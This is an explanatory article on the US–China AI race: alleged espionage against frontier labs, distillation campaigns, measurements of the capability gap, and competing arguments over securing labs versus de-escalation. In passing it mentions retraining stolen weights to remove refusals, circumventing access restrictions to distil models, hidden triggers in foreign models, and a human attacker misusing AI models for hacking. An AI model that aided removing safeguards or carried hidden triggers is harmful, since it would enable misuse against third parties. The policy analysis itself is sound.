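# Chinese Espionage, the US–China AI Race and AI Safety

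## What AI laboratories have to protect, and how fear of Chinese spying grew

American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence. The American companies are some months ahead, and they and their government accuse China of catching up partly by theft and copying. Many American politicians and executives treat this as a reason to hurry, arguing that a company that pauses to test its models will only fall behind a Chinese rival. Critics answer that people with something to sell exaggerate the threat, or that hurrying is itself the greater danger. The dispute depends on facts that are hard to establish from outside, including how much China has taken, whether guarding against spies makes AI any safer, and whether Chinese developers would slow down if American ones did.

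### What a thief could take

The dispute centres on frontier laboratories, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable models. A trained model consists of its weights, a very long list of numbers. The next flagship model from the Chinese developer Z.AI has roughly 3 trillion of them, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). At one byte per number, they would take up about three terabytes, which fits on a consumer hard drive.

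Someone who copies a model's weights can run the model privately without paying to train it, and can retrain it to remove any refusals its makers built in. But the thief does not get the next model, and a stolen one is soon outdated because new models come out every few months. Running it for many users also takes many advanced chips, and China has far fewer of these than the United States. *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (Just Security, 2026) cites a Federal Reserve analysis that put the US share of the world's high-end AI computing capacity at about 74 percent and China's at 14 percent.

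Algorithmic secrets are unpublished knowledge of how to train a better model with the same computing power. They keep their value longer than weights, because a thief can apply them to every later model, and they help most where chips are scarce. Some are short enough to pass on in a conversation, while others depend on skills learned through practice. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a congressional commission on China, Andrew Lohn (2026) compares these skills to the know-how behind extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest computer chips. The machines are hard to build even with stolen designs, and keeping them running takes decades of experience that only the engineers have. Lohn, who leads research on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, expects AI companies' know-how to become easier to steal as they hand more work to AI agents,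 because they write down procedures that only their staff used to know, and hackers can copy those records.

Designs for chips and data centres would help China with its scarcest resource, but slowly, because a factory still has to turn a chip design into a working chip. Smuggling finished chips is quicker, and Lohn estimates that trade at billions of dollars.

Laboratories also have to protect access to their models, which they sell. A customer can ask a model millions of questions and train another model on the answers, a technique called distillation. This produces an imitation without the original's weights or recipe. Access to a model that its maker holds back is worth more. Lohn's example is Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual skill at finding software flaws, which was not generally available when he testified in April 2026. He said China would have to steal Mythos to find out what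 it could do. He also said the companies hold a backlog of thousands of newly found software flaws, which lists of AI secrets rarely include. A spy service could start using that backlog the day it obtained it.

Lohn thinks Beijing wants all this less than Americans tend to assume. In his view, American companies are racing to build the most capable system at any cost, while Chinese companies are trying to get cheap models that are good enough for most purposes widely used. China blocks American AI services and has discouraged purchases of American chips, and it has reason to fear that a foreign model might contain hidden triggers. He calls the incentives to steal "mixed", but thinks they are growing now that the best models give an advantage in hacking.

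Security means protecting these things against theft and sabotage, while safety means preventing harm from the AI itself, through misuse or loss of control. If an employee walks out with a copy of the weights, security has failed. Lohn also describes a Chinese attacker who used Anthropic's models to attack a series of real victims. That was a failure of safety, because the attacker had access to the models and could misuse them without stealing anything from Anthropic.

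### How far Chinese models trail

The value of stolen secrets depends on how far behind the thief is. The American lead is usually measured as the number of months since an American model first performed as well as the best Chinese model does now. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one index. On that index, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to fourteen.

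The newest all-round measurement by a public body appears to be that of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the flagship of the Chinese company DeepSeek, in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. The method comes from the statistics of school examinations. Each model *i* has an ability θ, each task *j* has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

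$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j)$$

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function. It gives 50 percent when ability equals difficulty and climbs towards 100 percent as ability pulls ahead. CAISI looked for the abilities and difficulties that best fitted the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, with equal weight for cyber skills, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

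On the resulting scale, 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of tasks that DeepSeek V4 has a 50% chance of solving. The American model that performed most like DeepSeek V4 was GPT-5, then about eight months old.

DeepSeek had rated V4 more favorably. On the benchmarks in its own technical report, the model looked level with American models only two months old. CAISI had committed to its list of tests in advance, and two of them were not public. On one of these, a set of abstract puzzles called ARC-AGI-2, DeepSeek V4 scored 46 percent against 79 percent for GPT-5.5. On the other, which involves rewriting software in a different programming language, it scored 44 percent against 78 percent. On one set of competition mathematics problems, both models scored 96 percent. CAISI belongs to a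 government with a stake in the rivalry, but its procedure is harder to game than DeepSeek's.

Variation between tests also helps explain why the same lead can look negligible. Caixin Global, in *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026), cited Stanford University's AI Index, which put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. The state-owned China Daily, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), put it at around 3 percent in October and called that the lowest on record. These figures compare scores at one moment and can't be converted into months, and they are bound to be small on tests where every good model scores near the maximum.

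Then came Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026. The next day Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked K3 behind only the two newest American models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, concluded that the usual estimate of six to eight months no longer held, as the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce reported in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

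Moonshot's own results were less sweeping. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) counted 12 benchmarks on which K3 beat Claude Fable 5, out of the 35 that Moonshot chose to publish. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI jointly tested K3's hacking skills and found that it performed significantly worse than the most recent frontier models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

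The gap does seem to have narrowed, at least among open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two Chinese open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. This figure doesn't compare countries, but Chinese companies now make the best open-weight models. Most of this evidence fits a US lead of four to eight months, with a larger lead on unfamiliar tasks and a smaller one on well-known tests.

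These measurements cover only models that people outside the laboratories can test. The laboratories have stronger models in-house, so a thief who stole those would gain more than the published lead suggests. The lead also depends on what China already gets from the United States. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capability into a home-grown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from America, which includes smuggled chips, distillation and espionage. If the American part is large, cutting it off should widen the lead.

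There are early signs of this. Anonymous sources told The Business Times in November 2026 that better defences against distillation had helped to delay Z.AI's flagship, though companies miss release dates for many reasons. The sources also said Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost access to computing power abroad, which a new US rule restricts.

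### How the alarm grew

Americans were worried about Chinese industrial espionage before any of these companies existed. Lohn goes back more than twenty years to the Titan Rain attacks on the US government and its defence contractors, and then to Operation Aurora, in which hackers stole intellectual property from American technology companies in 2009. He remembers some optimism when Presidents Obama and Xi met in 2015 and China seemed ready to give up hacking for commercial gain, but he hears less optimism today.

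The first known break-in at a frontier laboratory had no established link to China. Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details from a forum where employees discussed their work, but did not reach the systems that held the models. OpenAI told its staff and board that April but did not tell the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The New York Times reported the breach in July 2024, citing people who knew of it, and said some employees feared China could do the same. Others in the company disagreed with them about how seriously OpenAI took security.

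Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on OpenAI's team for controlling future superhuman AI, was the best known of the worried employees. He said in a June 2024 podcast interview that he had written a memo calling the company's security "egregiously insufficient" against foreign theft of weights and algorithmic secrets. By his account, he shared it with board members after a security incident and received a formal warning for doing so. He said that when OpenAI dismissed him in the spring of 2024, it told him the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned again.

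OpenAI said it dismissed Aschenbrenner for leaking an internal planning document to outside researchers. A spokeswoman told The New York Times that his security concerns "did not lead to his separation", that the company disputed his description of its security, and that it had dealt with the 2023 intrusion before he joined. Public evidence does not establish which account is right. OpenAI had a reputation to defend, and Aschenbrenner later published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay urging the United States to lock down its laboratories and stay ahead of China, and founded an investment firm based on his expectations for AI.

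Fear of Chinese spying focused on a specific product in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a model that seemed to reason about as well as OpenAI's o1 at a reported training cost of roughly $6 million. Commentators called it a Sputnik moment. According to Just Security, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. This explanation suited both the government and OpenAI, because it implied that American chip controls had not failed and American companies had not overspent. The charge may still be true, but their interest in it is a reason to ask for the evidence.

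In a February 2026 memo to the House committee on China, OpenAI said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect American models' answers and had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. Anthropic and Google reported similar campaigns around the same time. All three compete with the companies they accused, and cheap Chinese models undercut their prices. The worry in 2024 had been about intruders and disloyal staff, but by 2026 it was largely about customers with disguised accounts. Lohn told the commission that these customers' conduct may or may not break existing American law.

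The White House made the accusation official on 23 April 2026. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote to federal agencies that actors based mainly in China were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models, according to Axios in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*. He promised to share intelligence with the companies. Semafor called the memo a serious escalation. The memo came weeks before President Trump was due in Beijing to seek economic concessions, and a public accusation could either give him leverage or make the concessions harder to get. Lohn testified a week later that Congress should demand assurances that the laboratories can protect their technology before helping them with energy, finance or lighter regulation.

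On 21 July, five days after the release of Kimi K3, former officials testified before the House Intelligence Committee, as Defense One reported in *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, said that China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at the frontier companies. H.R. McMaster, national security adviser in Trump's first term, complained that American counterintelligence had fallen far behind, partly because counterterrorism had drawn resources away after 2001. Ben Buchanan, who had advised the Biden White House on AI, attacked the Trump administration for easing chip exports to China. These witnesses have spent their careers in national security, and they asked for more security. In Defense One's account, none of them described a new theft from a laboratory.

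The press began covering the subject seriously in the autumn. Marketplace's *AI labs are becoming espionage targets* (2026) grouped together an affair between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a businesswoman with links to Chinese intelligence, an OpenAI engineer accused of planting a bug in the company's offices, and a former Google engineer's prison sentence for stealing AI trade secrets. Only the Google case involves a conviction. Huang disputes that the woman is a Chinese asset, according to PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (December 2026). The OpenAI engineer has pleaded not guilty, according to a November report by the Chinese outlet Ifeng, and a Wall Street Journal headline described the accused as Saudi, so the case is weak evidence about China.

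Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of large technology companies, complained on Marketplace that AI companies handle technology vital to defence without the security and oversight required of defence contractors. Ibrahim added that some AI companies might not want such requirements.

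## The case for staying ahead of China and locking laboratories down

Many people in Washington want to beat China simply because it is a rival. Others also think that advanced AI could end in catastrophe, and they see the American lead as a safety measure. The best-known version of their argument is Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) presents a milder version through two imagined futures. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backs President Trump's agenda, wants many of the same things for more traditional reasons, which its director of AI policy, Yusuf Mahmood, set out in *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (2026).

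Put together, the argument runs like this:

1. Advanced AI will decide which states hold military and political power.
2. An authoritarian state that led in AI would use it to repress its own people and dominate others.
3. A country with a comfortable lead can afford to slow down and make its AI safe, while countries in a close race cannot.
4. Theft destroys the lead, however much the leader has spent on it.
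5. The United States must therefore guard its laboratories against spies and keep advanced chips away from China.

Only Aschenbrenner defends every step of this argument at length. Mahmood never argues that a lead gives more time for safety, and Anthropic's paper covers laboratory security only briefly.

### Power, and who would hold it

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay, Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War to show how decisive a technological lead can be. He writes that Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks to Iraq's more than 3,000. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, to open a similar gap quickly, because billions of automated scientists could make a century of military advances in less than a decade. A country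 that built it one to three years before its rival could then win just as easily. He thinks this holds even against nuclear powers, since better sensors could find their submarines and tiny drones could disable their missiles.

Anthropic claims less than Aschenbrenner. It dislikes the word "race", which suggests a finish line, and expects a long contest for advantage. Its most concrete example is its own model Mythos. It argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built a similar model first, the Communist Party would have been the first to hack with it. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes the same difference in wording between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has written of "robust military superiority", and Aschenbrenner, who writes of a decisive advantage. The difference matters because a temporary edge in hacking justifies much less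 risk-taking than a single chance to avoid conquest.

Aschenbrenner and Anthropic both warn that AI could strengthen repression. Dictators have always needed people to do their policing and fighting, and people sometimes refuse. Obedient machines would remove that limit, and Aschenbrenner fears that they could make a dictatorship permanent. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where the Chinese police already use facial recognition and biometric data on a huge scale. Aschenbrenner admits that he does not know what the Chinese leadership intends, but he thinks the possible loss is too large to rely on its restraint. He accepts that the same reasoning applies to Americans, and thinks the head of a private company with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the US government.

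### A lead as time for safety

Amodei said in an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, that if America is two years ahead, "maybe we can spend six months of those two years" on making its AI safe and still be ahead. If the two countries are level, he argued, each has to worry both that the other's AI is dangerous and that the other will use it to dominate, so neither can stop. He agreed with opponents of American safety laws that a country which slows down alone in a close race will lose. He also thought two years was the largest lead anyone could hope for.

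Aschenbrenner uses similar numbers and says more about how the extra time would be used. He expects an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their successors within months. In his chapter on *Superalignment*, the problem of controlling AI that is smarter than its supervisors, he wants laboratories to be willing to commit a large share of their computing power during that period to automated safety research, and to delay a training run when their measurements look doubtful. A laboratory could take six months for this and stay ahead if its lead were two years, but not if it were two months.

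He calls the alternative, a safety treaty with China, "fanciful", because any government that took AI seriously enough to sign one would also see how much it could gain by cheating. He would offer China a deal only once America had clearly won. America would share some of the benefits and promise non-interference, and in return China would accept limits on dangerous uses.

If the US now leads China by four to eight months, a six-month pause would use up most or all of that lead. For now, the argument therefore supports widening the lead first and being careful later.

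### How theft would end it

In *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner ranks algorithmic secrets above chips. He estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of about 3.2 each year. Keeping those secrets for two years would be worth ten times as much computing power, and keeping them for four years would be worth a hundred times as much. He guesses that American chip controls tripled Chinese laboratories' computing costs. By these estimates, a spy who stole one year's secrets would cancel out the effect of the chip controls.

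He worries more about the theft of model weights as models improve. He most fears the theft of a model that can do AI research by itself, just as that research begins to accelerate. He treats security as part of safety because such a theft could let China start its own intelligence explosion the same week, and both countries would then rush through the most dangerous period with no time for precautions.

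Some people object that strict security would slow American research. He replies that a country that works at 90 percent of full speed and keeps its secrets has a larger advantage than one that works at full speed and loses everything. He also explains that companies don't act on this because each would be delayed while its American competitors moved ahead. His comparison of the two countries favors his side because it assumes that strict security works perfectly and that, without it, everything is stolen.

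There is little good evidence that such theft is common. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by the consultancy Gladstone AI, draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including staff at the top laboratories. Mahmood cites its account of researchers joking that their employer is the leading Chinese AI laboratory, because spies are probably watching everything it does. He also reports that insiders believe foreign states regularly steal weights. This shows that staff have little faith in their employers' security, but it doesn't prove that anything has been stolen.

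Chinese models have stayed a few months behind since early 2025. Mahmood also argues that copying explains this better than independent invention does. But companies that learn from published research and work with fewer chips might also stay a steady distance behind.

### Chips, guards and a government project

The sharpest disagreement is over what China lacks. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that China could probably make enough chips with its existing factories, and that it could build power plants faster than America because it had added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as America has in total. That left secrets as the thing to protect. Anthropic thinks Chinese companies have the talent and the electricity but can't get enough chips. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for the company, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable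 factor" that could let China close the gap.

So far Anthropic looks closer to the truth. Its paper cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, and Chinese executives themselves complain of shortages.

Anthropic asks Washington to stop chip smuggling and the use of restricted chips in foreign data centres, and to tighten controls on chipmaking tools. It also asks for action against distillation and help selling American AI abroad. None of these requests covers protecting model weights from spies, although Amodei had told ChinaTalk that keeping the best models from foreign states for two years would be "quite challenging" and would need the government's help.

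Mahmood would let the Pentagon set minimum security standards for every large AI developer, including those with no military contracts, and would have the National Security Agency test the developers with mock attacks. He also worries about their staff. By one estimate, 38 percent of the top AI researchers at American institutions took their first degree in China, and Chinese law obliges citizens to help the intelligence services. Amodei, however, wants more Chinese-trained researchers in America. He told ChinaTalk that his first hope for DeepSeek's engineers was that they would come and work there.

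Aschenbrenner goes much further on security. He wants data centres cut off from the internet and guarded like military bases, and he wants researchers to hold clearances and work in rooms built for classified material. He doubts any company could manage this alone, and in *The Project* he predicts the government will be running the effort by 2027 or 2028. The companies might stay private and work as contractors, much as Boeing does.

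Anthropic's paper does not propose this, and Mahmood rejects the idea in testimony to Congress, *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (2026). A congressional commission had recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. Mahmood answered that American AI thrives on private competition, and that nationalisation is what a struggling China might try.

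### Anthropic's two futures

Both of Anthropic's scenarios take place in 2028, when the company expects AI to amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center". In the first, the United States has closed the loopholes in its chip controls and disrupted distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. When an American laboratory makes an advance as large as Mythos, China doesn't match it until 2029 or 2030. Other countries align with the United States, which gains leverage over China, including on AI safety.

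In the second scenario, the US government has left the loopholes open or loosened the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China deploys them faster in its economy and armed forces. Its hackers have got further into other countries' infrastructure. Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap, adequate AI across the developing world.

The gap in this second future is about the same as today's. Anthropic is in effect warning that the same gap will be more dangerous once the models are much more powerful.

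Anthropic says only that a lead of 12 to 24 months "may be possible", if America cuts off both illicit chips and distillation. It cites a study which found that tighter controls would give America about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector, but it does not explain how to turn that ratio into months. Aschenbrenner's rates allow a rough check. Suppose both countries have equally good algorithms, but the follower has one-eleventh of the computing power. It will reach the leader's present level after

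$$t = \frac{\log_{10} 11}{r}\ \text{years}$$

where *r* is the number of orders of magnitude by which the follower's effective computing power grows each year. Aschenbrenner attributes about half an order of magnitude a year to algorithms and a similar amount to more hardware, so *r* is about 1 and the lag is 12 to 13 months. If chip controls stopped China's hardware from growing at all, *r* would fall to 0.5 and the lag would be 25 months.

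Anthropic's range is therefore believable only if the controls work very well. The calculation also assumes that both countries spread their chips across companies in the same way. China could shorten the lag by pooling its chips in one laboratory, which Mahmood thinks it may do. The evidence since May is mixed. Kimi K3 brought China closer, but in November Washington restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad, one of the loopholes Anthropic wanted closed.

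### Would anyone spend the lead?

A country with a lead may use it to get further ahead. In the good future Anthropic describes, the lead keeps growing and nobody pauses. Anthropic argues that a close race would push companies to skip safety tests and make governments afraid to regulate. But less pressure from China would not by itself make anyone slow down, because American laboratories also race each other.

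Amodei answered part of this in the ChinaTalk interview. A country can get ahead by moving faster or by slowing its rival, and chip controls slow the rival, so they add time without using any up. The US government can also order all American companies to take the same precautions, whereas nobody can give such an order to both America and China. He said of the plan, "It may be futile, it may not work out."

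Aschenbrenner has less faith in the companies. He wrote in 2024 that no laboratory had shown much willingness to make sacrifices for safety, and that competition could push all of them to race through the intelligence explosion. He doubts that ordinary regulation could keep up if the situation changed every week. This is another reason he wants a government project, in which a single chain of command could decide to delay a training run. He is not confident that the government would decide well, but he believes start-ups would do worse.

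Some evidence now suggests that people who hold this view are sincere about using the lead to slow down. In September 2026, Amodei called for slower growth in AI capabilities in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In the same essay, he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the machines that make them, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

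But others who want to beat China were hostile. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) sided with President Trump's view that winning comes first. People who agree about chips and spies may disagree as soon as someone proposes using the lead to proceed more cautiously, and the argument offers no good way to keep them united.

### What has to be true

The case for staying ahead depends on a lead large and lasting enough to matter. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* argues that neither country is likely to stay far enough ahead to spread its values unchallenged for long.

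The argument also assumes that Chinese progress depends heavily on what China takes from America. If it doesn't, better security will not widen the gap. Mahmood told Congress that the gains from different kinds of theft are hard to quantify and that the extent of state support is partly unknown. Aschenbrenner forecast in June 2024 that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. That period has ended, and nobody has publicly shown that such a leak occurred, though a successful theft might well stay secret.

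The defences have to work against a determined state. A security expert told Aschenbrenner that even after a private company's crash security programme, China could probably still steal the model weights if it made the theft its top priority. Chip controls also have to last through the years that matter.

The last two claims the argument needs are about intentions. One is that American companies and officials will be willing to give up some of their lead for safety when the time comes. The other is that China won't agree to slow down, because if it would, both countries could gain time for safety without either needing a lead.

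## The case that the race is exaggerated and makes itself real

Some critics of the case for staying ahead doubt its premise that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they point out that most of the people who say so are American. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argues this in his 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes this line from it: "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win."

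This view combines three claims, each of which could be true without the others: China has worked harder at using AI throughout its economy than at building superintelligence, the real race is among American companies, and talk of a race with China can provoke one. All three are compatible with real technological competition between the two countries. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, accepts that the competition is real but objects to the idea of a finish line that gives whoever crosses it first a permanent advantage.

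### Who is racing whom

In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, an article for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the independent researcher Kristy Loke write that most of Beijing's influential policy advisers doubt that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks, is close. They found no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project for AGI. American officials have few doubts about the race. "The U.S. cannot lose to China in the AI arms race," said Interior Secretary Doug Burgum in a clip played on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026). Garrison Lovely notes in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* that the United States has a government commission publicly calling for such a race and China does not.

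Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke think American companies are racing one another and using China as the excuse. But a race among companies doesn't rule out a race among states. *AI and Global Security* (2026), a Hoover Institution working paper, describes both races as happening at once and calls them "barely controlled". Each race can also speed up the other. For example, when OpenAI hurries to beat Anthropic, Beijing sees the United States moving faster.

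The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) add in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that a leader that speeds up often makes its followers faster too. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that worked through problems at length before answering. OpenAI disclosed little about its methods, but DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Stricter security would not have prevented this, because the most valuable secret was that the approach worked, and OpenAI revealed that to competitors by selling the product.

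Arbel and Tokson admit that some technological leads, such as the one in stealth aircraft, have lasted for decades, but they think AI knowledge spreads too easily for a lead in AI to last that long. They also expect diminishing returns if AI begins to improve itself. Ó hÉigeartaigh, by contrast, finds it plausible that the leader could at some point make its advantage permanent, but he argues that China isn't racing to do so.

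### Who gains from the story

AI companies can gain money and political favours by saying that the US is in a race with China, so their claims about it deserve extra scrutiny. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article based partly on research with Ó hÉigeartaigh, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. When the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times while arguing for measures such as new data centres, government purchases of AI and looser copyright rules. Other companies have cited China to argue against regulation.

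The idea of a race with China can support opposite policies. Anthropic says America must keep its chips from China to win, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

This is a reason to check the claim, but it doesn't refute it. Transformer accepts that some people who warn about China are sincere. China could also gain from the opposite claim, since the US might relax its chip controls if it felt less threatened. *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (Liang, 2026), an opinion piece in the state magazine Beijing Review, is therefore weak evidence of what Beijing intends.

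Chinese officials evidently care about who is ahead in AI too. *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) reports that when DeepSeek released R1, the state news agency Xinhua celebrated it as a breakthrough that had put China in front. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story of a race to superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Xinhua's coverage doesn't contradict this narrower claim, because it was about a good model rather than superintelligence.

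### How talk could start a race

In what international relations scholars call a "security dilemma", one state's defensive steps look to another like preparations for attack. The second state arms in response, which seems to confirm the first state's fears, and both end up less safe although neither wanted a fight. The dilemma is hard to escape because the same weapons, or the same AI models, often serve both defence and attack.

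Liu and Widder found something similar in how American officials and Chinese state media discussed the chips behind R1. DeepSeek had used Nvidia's H800, a reduced-performance processor that Nvidia designed to sell legally to China. A House committee took DeepSeek's success as evidence that the controls leaked and needed tightening, while Xinhua's website said it showed that the controls had failed, and that sanctions only push Chinese companies to innovate for themselves. Both governments saw the same chip as a reason to push harder. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which harsher American controls lead a cornered China to look for leverage, possibly around Taiwan.

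An American lead can have this effect even if Americans want it only to gain time for safety work. In *The Race to What?*, a reply to Amodei's essay on pacing, Bauschard (2026) warns that a lead Americans regard as a safety margin could make China think it is running out of time.

Whether talk can turn a country that isn't racing into one that is depends on what that country wants most. Suppose Beijing values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a race between both countries at 1, and holding back while America races at 0. Let *q* be the probability it gives to America racing. Holding back is then worth 4(1 − *q*) on average, and racing is worth 3(1 − *q*) + *q*. Beijing does better by racing when

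$$3(1-q) + q > 4(1-q), \quad \text{that is, when } q > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

American speeches that raised *q* from 0.4 to 0.6 would be enough to start a race. But if Beijing would rather race alone than see both countries hold back, which swaps the 4 and the 3, racing is its better choice whatever America does, and the speeches make no difference. The numbers are invented, but they show where the two camps disagree. Aschenbrenner expects any government that understands superintelligence to want it for itself, while the self-fulfilling argument works only if China would prefer that neither country race.

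Ó hÉigeartaigh adds that some officials want to win a race to superintelligence, while others think superintelligence is a fantasy and want to stay ahead in an important industry. Both groups may support some of the same data centres and chip controls, so a rival would struggle to tell which motive is behind them. He asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if leaders had held very different ideas of what a nuclear weapon could do.

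### The missile gap

Critics of race talk often cite the Cold War as a precedent. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear adviser, wrote in a memoir that American experts in the late 1950s believed they were in "a desperate race with a powerful, totalitarian opponent". An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) cites him in a warning against mistaken sprints for new weapons. The experts thought the Soviet Union was well ahead in long-range missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. By late 1961, satellite photographs had revealed only a handful of Soviet intercontinental missiles, fewer than the United States had. The United States still built a thousand Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union built more missiles too and had overtaken the United States by the early 1970s, although its retreat in the Cuban missile crisis had given it another reason to build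 them.

The missile gap comparison is a useful warning about motives, because the US Air Force wanted missiles, Kennedy wanted votes, and hardly anyone outside government could check the figures. It is a weaker guide to China's abilities. In 1960 Americans wrongly believed they were behind, whereas today outsiders can test the best Chinese models, and a gap of only a few months shows that China is a real competitor.

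Outsiders can't test whether Beijing has a secret programme, or what it would do with one. Satellite photographs won't settle that as neatly as they settled the missile question, because an intercontinental missile has one purpose, while the same data centre can run a shopping assistant or train a model meant to do AI research. The nearest equivalent to the photographs would be evidence of where China's scarce chips are. Transformer reports no concerted move by the Chinese government to centralise computing power, which a serious state-led push for AGI would require.

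Exaggeration can also come from treating every difference as a danger. RAND's *Beyond the 'Mine Shaft Gap'* (2023) takes its title from the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which American leaders facing nuclear war start to worry that the Soviets might have better mine shafts to hide in. Bauschard similarly asks what a country with a lead in AI is ahead in. One country could have the best model for mathematics while the other has more robots in its factories, and only some such differences change what either could do to the other in a war.

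### Three ways to lose

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) considers what harm a race would do, rather than whether there is one. It names three risks: that the United States loses the race, that the race causes a war, and that humans lose control of AI.

Advocates of racing tend to pass over the risk of losing. At most one country can win, and it might not be the United States. If China would not otherwise have tried to win, Americans who provoke it into trying create a competitor that might succeed.

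War could start in several ways. Nobody can count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so each side could overestimate its chances in a fight. A state might use its nuclear weapons first if it fears that its rival's AI will soon be able to destroy them. A weaker state might hand launch decisions to machines, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a partial precedent. Or one state might attack the other's data centres to stop it from reaching superintelligence first. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) calls such a race self-defeating, because the greater the advantage superintelligence would give the winner, the more reason a rival has to attack before anyone gets it.

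Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt this second risk. Leaders tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and because China and America both have nuclear weapons, an attack over seemingly harmless research is hard to imagine. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence. But if leaders' disbelief helps keep the peace, Americans who persuade Beijing that superintelligence will decide everything are also making war more likely.

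Unlike earlier arms races, a race to build powerful AI carries the risk of losing control of the technology. It is faster and easier to build powerful AI without making it safe, so a race favours whoever takes the least care. Racing also leaves less time for safety research and makes cooperation on it harder. Leaders who fear defeat enough might accept a serious chance of catastrophe, much as some people in the Cold War said they would be better dead than Red. There are already signs of this attitude. Arbel and Tokson quote Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who said of military AI that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He was talking about weapons systems, not superintelligence, but the trade-off between speed and safety is the same.

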